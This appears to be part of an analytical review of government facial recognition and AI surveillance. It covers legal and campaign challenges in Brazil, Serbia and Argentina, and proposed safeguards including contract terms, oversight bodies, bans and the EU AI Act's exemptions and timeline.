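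The best-known challenge came in São Paulo, where the state-owned subway company was installing facial recognition on a network with about four million daily users. Public defenders, Article 19, the consumer institute Idec and the media group Intervozes sued in March 2022 to stop it, as Intervozes' *Lawsuit calls for a ban on the use of facial recognition technologies* explains. The case went to Judge Cynthia Thomé, according to the São Paulo state court's file (TJSP, 2022). Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022) quotes Sheila de Carvalho of Article 19, who hoped the case would shape how judges across Brazil applied the new data protection law.

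Simão and Santos write that the suit "managed to prevent implementation", but according to the company's appeal papers at TJSP, the order only barred it from capturing and processing passengers' biometric data for facial recognition. The company could go on installing the equipment. The order was also interim, made before any trial, and it is unclear how the appeal and the main case ended, so the suit can't be counted as a lasting win.

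Another subway case did end in a penalty. ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4, had used facial recognition on passengers for advertising. In May 2023 an appeal court upheld the judgment against the company and raised the fine fivefold, to 500,000 reais (about $100,000), according to Idec (2023), which had brought the suit.

Meanwhile, facial recognition spread in Brazil, which had 442 projects by September 2025. These could monitor 87 million people, or roughly two in five Brazilians. The figures come from *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation for the Chamber of Deputies by Nunes, the coordinator of the research centre CESeC. Like Feldstein's index, they measure the equipment's reach but provide little information about how police use it.

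São Paulo's city government now runs its own camera network with facial recognition, called Smart Sampa. In October 2026 the news site UOL revealed a leak of 181 usernames and passwords, personal records of more than 6,000 security agents, and instructions for copying the platform's interface. The National Human Rights Council asked the city to suspend the programme, according to Crobelatti's *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (2026). Kerley's essay is mostly about what governments and vendors might do with such a system, but here security failures had also given unauthorised outsiders access.

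Brazilian regulators have acted more firmly on schools. In August 2026 the national data protection agency suspended facial recognition for taking school attendance in the state of Paraná. The agency found that the law behind the scheme had no adequate rule for handling sensitive data and saw risks in how the data were secured and managed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Agência suspende uso de reconhecimento facial para chamadas escolares no Paraná* (2026).

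### Serbia

In *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*, Danilo Krivokapić describes a campaign he helped to run as director of the digital rights group SHARE Foundation. In early 2019 Serbia's interior minister and police director announced that they would put 1,000 Huawei cameras in Belgrade, with software to recognise faces and number plates. Krivokapić says they did not disclose the price or technical scope, or explain why the system was needed and what safeguards it would have. Officials also rejected many of SHARE's freedom of information requests.

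SHARE reconstructed part of the story. Serbia and China had signed an undisclosed agreement on economic and technical cooperation in 2009, and agreements with Huawei followed in 2014 and 2017. Much of the missing detail was in a case study on Huawei's own website, which described the cameras and an upgrade to the ministry's command and data centre, and gave the dates of the deals. The page disappeared the day after SHARE publicised it, but an archived copy survives. The removal suggests that somebody was embarrassed, though Huawei might also have taken the page down because its customer complained.

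The group then asked the public to help find the cameras, and volunteers reported locations and technical features under the hashtag #hiljadekamera ("thousands of cameras"). The resulting map looked very different from the short list the police had issued. SHARE also put stickers with QR codes on camera poles, made short documentaries and sold streetwear to raise money. Covid restrictions made it hard to judge how many people were paying attention, but a separate fundraising appeal passed its first target in less than a week.

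In late summer 2021, SHARE noticed that the Interior Ministry's consultation on a new police law was about to close with hardly anyone aware of it. The bill would have given mass biometric surveillance a legal basis. SHARE collected objections from members of the European Parliament and from human rights groups, the local press covered the story widely, and the government withdrew the bill within two days. Serbia is a candidate to join the EU, which probably gave the European criticism extra force. The ministry tried again with a new draft in December 2022 and withdrew that one too.

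Neither withdrawal removed any cameras, but both left the police without clear legal authority to use facial recognition on the footage. That matters much less if the police don't obey the law, and Krivokapić had reason to doubt they would, having seen digital rights violations that the legal system never properly addressed. But his essay contains no instance of the police identifying anybody by face. It documents a secretive purchase and an effective campaign, but doesn't establish whether the system was ever abused.

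### Argentina

Eduardo Ferreyra's essay, *Overcoming Obstacles to Surveillance Research*, is closer to a manual for researchers. His organisation, Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), had tried to find out which surveillance systems Argentine governments were using and who had made them. Some local authorities refused its information requests on grounds of trade secrecy or public security, and others never replied. Argentina has an access to information law with penalties for officials who break it, but Ferreyra says the legal process is too slow to help.

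The companies were no more forthcoming, and none replied when ADC emailed the few addresses it could find. Manufacturers have their headquarters abroad, and officials tend to buy through local suppliers, so the manufacturer's name may not come up.

So ADC turned to material that vendors had written for other customers. The Japanese company NEC had advertised its work in Tigre, a town near Buenos Aires, as a success story, and said in its brochure that it had supplied cameras, number plate readers and facial recognition. Other information came from journalists. The technology magazine OneZero reported that the city of Buenos Aires was using facial recognition software from a Russian company, though Ferreyra is careful to call this an allegation.

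Marketing is decent evidence that a company sold something, because a vendor has little reason to invent a customer who could contradict it. But Huawei's crime figures for Kenya showed that marketing is poor evidence that a product works. It also can't show whether the police still use the system, or on whom.

Ferreyra advises campaigners to share research with other groups, work with sympathetic journalists and involve international organisations, since governments worry about their image abroad. He gives the example of Argentina's government, which removed private data about children suspected of crimes from a public database after Human Rights Watch wrote to the president. He also advises campaigners to raise concrete dangers, such as criminals stealing biometric data, because people who fear crime may not be persuaded by arguments about privacy. Campaigners can now cite the São Paulo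 leak as a good example of such dangers.

Argentine courts were more useful than Ferreyra expected. Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition in 2019 to look for fugitives. In April 2022, two months before his essay appeared, a city judge suspended it amid evidence that officials had requested national identity records of people who were not wanted, including the vice president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. The city denied misusing the data. In September another judge ruled that the city had acted unconstitutionally by launching the system without the oversight the law required, and an appeal court upheld that ruling in April 2023. The judges objected to the missing controls but did not forbid facial recognition itself, so the city could seek to restart the system once those controls were in place. The first order came three years after the launch, which supports Ferreyra's complaint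 about delay.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Mauritians defeated a published proposal, Serbians defeated two bills, and judges in São Paulo and Buenos Aires restricted the recognition software, but none of these efforts removed the cameras. A city that keeps its cameras can add or reactivate the software later if a new ruling or a change in the law allows it. Mauritius is now considering new software for a network it already owns.

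The four cases can't show how common abuse is, because the Forum chose countries where researchers were already worried. It included no city that had published its contracts, consulted residents and then used its cameras sensibly, so the cases also can't show whether such cities are rare.

The case studies are weak evidence that cameras cause democratic backsliding. Kasenally notes that Mauritius's democratic decline accelerated in 2017, as the Safe City project was getting under way, and asks whether the two are linked. The cameras can't have started the decline, because the government didn't launch the system until December 2019. It seems more likely that the same concentration of power produced both the decline and the project's secret contract. Krivokapić says that Serbia's civil rights record was also already worsening when officials announced the Belgrade cameras.

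Most of the authors have a stake in the argument. Krivokapić and Ferreyra work for groups that campaign on surveillance, and Article 19, which worked on the Brazilian study, was a plaintiff in the subway suit. Kasenally is an academic but hardly neutral. Campaigners may exaggerate how much their efforts achieved, and the Serbian government could have had other reasons for dropping a bill in two days. Their complaint about secrecy is much harder to dismiss, because in Mauritius it comes from the state's own auditors, who had a constitutional right to see the contracts but couldn't get them.

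## The safeguards proposed and what became of them

Kerley's essay for the National Endowment for Democracy calls for campaigners, oversight institutions and the wider public to have a say in digital projects, though she admits that good participatory models are perhaps harder to identify than the risks. Most of the more specific proposals come from Feldstein in the June report and from Simão and Santos in the December one.

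### Before the purchase

A city can change or abandon a project most easily before it signs anything. Krivokapić thought Belgrade needed an open, informed debate about the cameras, however useful they might turn out to be. Feldstein wants civil society groups to help write the rules as equal partners instead of commenting on a finished draft. A consultation also has to reach people, which the one on Serbia's police bill failed to do.

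Control over money seems to help. Feldstein says that campaigners and members of parliament in the Philippines together caused long delays in funding "Safe Philippines", a Huawei surveillance project.

San Francisco went further in 2019, barring city departments from using facial recognition and requiring them to get approval from elected supervisors before buying other surveillance technology. But in March 2024 voters let the police try out new tools for up to a year before submitting a policy on their use. Public participation can therefore lead to more surveillance as well as less.

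Feldstein also proposes human rights impact assessments for particular uses, such as police drones that watch crowds at protests. The assessors might ask whom the drones would film, how long the police would keep the footage, whether people would stay at home for fear of being identified, and whether officers on foot could do the same job. An assessment of drones in general couldn't answer most of these questions. The assessors should also list the databases that the police could combine with the footage, to catch the dangers of data fusion. The police would then change the plan or drop it.

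Simão and Santos think such assessments should be standard practice. They also question whether a city needs a conventional vendor, since it could work with universities, social movements or independent collectives instead. Their example is Contagem, in southeast Brazil, which worked with civil society groups to improve its computer systems and make its contracts more transparent. The example is encouraging but modest, because a local collective that can help a city manage its contracts probably can't build a network of several thousand cameras.

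### In the contract

To close the gaps Simão and Santos found in Brazil, a contract would need to specify who controls the data, what the vendor may do with it, and what the vendor must return or delete when the contract ends. A city can also set such terms for all its projects. Vinhedo, near São Paulo, passed Brazil's first municipal data protection act in 2018.

Simão and Santos also want cities and vendors to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Under the UN principles, companies are expected to check whether they are contributing to abuses and to deal with any harm. Technical standards, by contrast, are mainly meant to make equipment from different companies work together.

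Without this compatibility, a city can become dependent on one vendor. Suppose a city buys a camera platform that works only with the vendor's own cameras. Five years later, it wants 500 more. A rival offers them for $3 million, but the city would have to spend another $5 million replacing the platform. The original vendor can therefore charge almost $8 million for 500 cameras and still be cheaper. Simão and Santos warn that a vendor in this position may gain a near monopoly over the city's later contracts, drain its budget and exploit residents' data.

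If the contract had required a common standard, the rival's cameras would have worked with the old platform and the vendor would have had to compete with the $3 million offer. Non-proprietary software similarly opens maintenance to other companies, which can inspect and repair the code. Simão and Santos recommend it only where security and the city's capacity allow. A town with two computer technicians may end up depending on a consultant instead of a vendor.

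They don't discuss one drawback of compatibility, which is that common standards also make it easier to combine camera footage with phone records and meter readings. A city that requires compatible equipment therefore has more need for strict limits on which data officials may combine.

Feldstein also endorses terms that Privacy International proposed for deals between governments and surveillance companies. They cover transparency, proper procurement, accountability, oversight, legality, necessity and proportionality, and redress for people who are harmed. They are meant to stop companies from using trade secrecy to hide what they do for the state. A clause guaranteeing auditors access would have removed the Mauritian police's excuse for withholding the Safe City contracts. But the government and the vendor may both prefer secrecy, so a law requiring disclosure would be more reliable than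 a clause they can leave out.

### Once the system is running

Feldstein wants governments to require periodic risk reports from every agency that uses AI surveillance. The reports would cover how the agency protects the data it collects and whether flaws in the underlying data lead to discrimination. He also proposes oversight bodies, such as national task forces, that include civil society and outside experts. And he wants to limit governments' use of data brokers, which sell personal information on millions of people, because police can otherwise buy data they would struggle to collect themselves.

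An agency that reports on itself has a reason to judge itself favorably. Feldstein's oversight bodies could correct for this only if they can demand documents and stop a system, and he doesn't describe their powers in detail. Even formal powers may not be enough, as the Mauritian auditors found.

Most of these safeguards also depend on the institutions that Kerley and Feldstein think are failing. Canada could probably set up a good oversight body, but a government that ignores its courts could fill one with its allies. In swing states, rules that outsiders can check, such as a duty to publish every contract, may work better because a journalist can see whether the government has obeyed. Ferreyra mainly advises campaigners, and his methods for uncovering hidden deals are useful because they don't require officials to cooperate.

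### Should governments ban facial recognition in public?

In June 2022 a group of Brazilian organisations launched "Tire meu rosto da sua mira" ("take my face out of your sight"), a campaign to ban facial recognition in all public security work. Simão and Santos report that police use of the software had increased the number of people wrongly identified as criminals, and that it misidentifies Black and transgender people more often than others. The UN human rights office had proposed a milder moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until safeguards exist.

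More accurate software weakens the objection about errors, but others would remain even if it never made a mistake. The police must scan everybody who walks past to find one wanted person, and nobody can change their face as they would a stolen password. A system bought for one purpose also tends to be used for others, as the Mauritian cameras were for traffic offences.

The case for limited use rests on emergencies. If somebody has abducted a child, scanning a railway station crowd for one face and immediately deleting everyone else's data seems a small intrusion for a large possible benefit. According to *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, the UK Information Commissioner took a similar position. The commissioner thought live facial recognition should be used only when strictly necessary, so police might use it to find a known terrorist but not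 to identify suspects in minor crimes.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can enforce such limits. If the law allows exceptions, an outsider who sees the software in use can't tell whether the police are acting legally without knowing who is on the watchlist and who approved it. A complete ban avoids this problem because any use is illegal. That makes a ban more attractive where courts are weak, though a government willing to ignore limits may also ignore a ban.

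Both approaches exist in the United States. *Beyond surveillance* divides existing and proposed American rules for government agencies into three types: prohibition, special permission and discretion. Under discretion, agencies are free to use facial recognition without an explicit law. Portland, Oregon, chose prohibition. The campaign in Brazil has not won its ban, and facial recognition has kept spreading there.

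In May 2022, while the EU was still debating its AI Act, Feldstein predicted that lawmakers were more likely to restrict technologies, such as by requiring court approval or limiting how long data is kept, than to ban whole categories of them. He was largely right about police use of facial recognition. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023, but the provisional deal reached that December departed from that position, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

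### The EU's rules in 2026

The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in 2024. It prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

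Each use requires approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, much as Feldstein recommended. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that each national government decides whether to allow the exceptions, and that rights groups complain the exceptions weaken the law's protection.

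The prohibition covers only live identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes this from searching recordings afterwards, which the Act treats as "high-risk" and regulates less strictly. The difference may mean little to a protester, because police who can't identify a crowd live can record it and run the software the next day.

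The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, including the one on live police identification |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for enforcing the prohibitions |
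| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems that identify people remotely |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The August 2030 deadline gives cities a reason to buy early. If a police force installs software in November 2027 to search recordings, and doesn't significantly change the software's design, it has until that deadline to meet the new duties. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

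There is little evidence so far of how well the prohibitions work. A year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most governments at the consultation meeting saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, partly because they had little experience with it.

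The Commission also considered emotion recognition, software that claims to infer people's feelings from their faces or voices. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. Several respondents wanted the ban extended to migration control. The Commission saw no immediate need because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. Those rules had not yet begun to apply, so such evidence was unlikely to exist.

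The Act also has gaps that matter for Kerley's argument. It exempts systems used only for national security, the same justification that lets the Mauritian prime minister set aside data protection. It doesn't stop European companies from selling foreign police forces tools for uses that would be illegal at home. None of the four countries in the case studies belongs to the EU, although Serbia would have to adopt the Act to join.

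### An international body for surveillance

Feldstein's most ambitious proposal is a permanent international organisation of governments, companies and civil society groups that would work on surveillance issues. It would develop standards for responsible use, sponsor research, help design laws and bring campaigners and software engineers together to address problems before a product reached the market. He cites the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and rights groups discuss privacy and free expression, as a partial model.

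He would admit only governments and companies with good records on surveillance. That would exclude Egypt and Pakistan, along with the spyware maker NSO Group and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. He wants to avoid the problem at the UN Human Rights Council, where governments with appalling records regularly win seats.

Strict entry rules would protect the standards but leave out many of those whose behaviour most needs to change. Pakistan, for example, is on Feldstein's own list of swing states. Applied consistently, his rule might also exclude some democracies whose surveillance he criticises, such as the United States and Israel. Wide membership, however, would probably lead to standards weak enough for Egypt to accept. A small group could still have some influence if its members refused to buy from companies that broke its rules.

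No organisation with this mandate appears to exist in 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that support internet freedom, published principles on government surveillance in 2023, but they are voluntary. The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, covers commercial spyware and hacking tools, not street cameras.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose wide membership for its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The first ten signatories included the EU, the United States and three countries on Feldstein's list of swing states: Georgia, Moldova and Israel. Under the convention, members must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights and democracy, provide effective oversight and consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. They should also put important questions about AI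 to public discussion, which is close to what Kerley wanted.

The convention's obligations are loose in return for this breadth. It doesn't prohibit facial recognition, and its members needn't apply it to activities that protect national security. It binds only countries that ratify it, and it can't take effect until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so.
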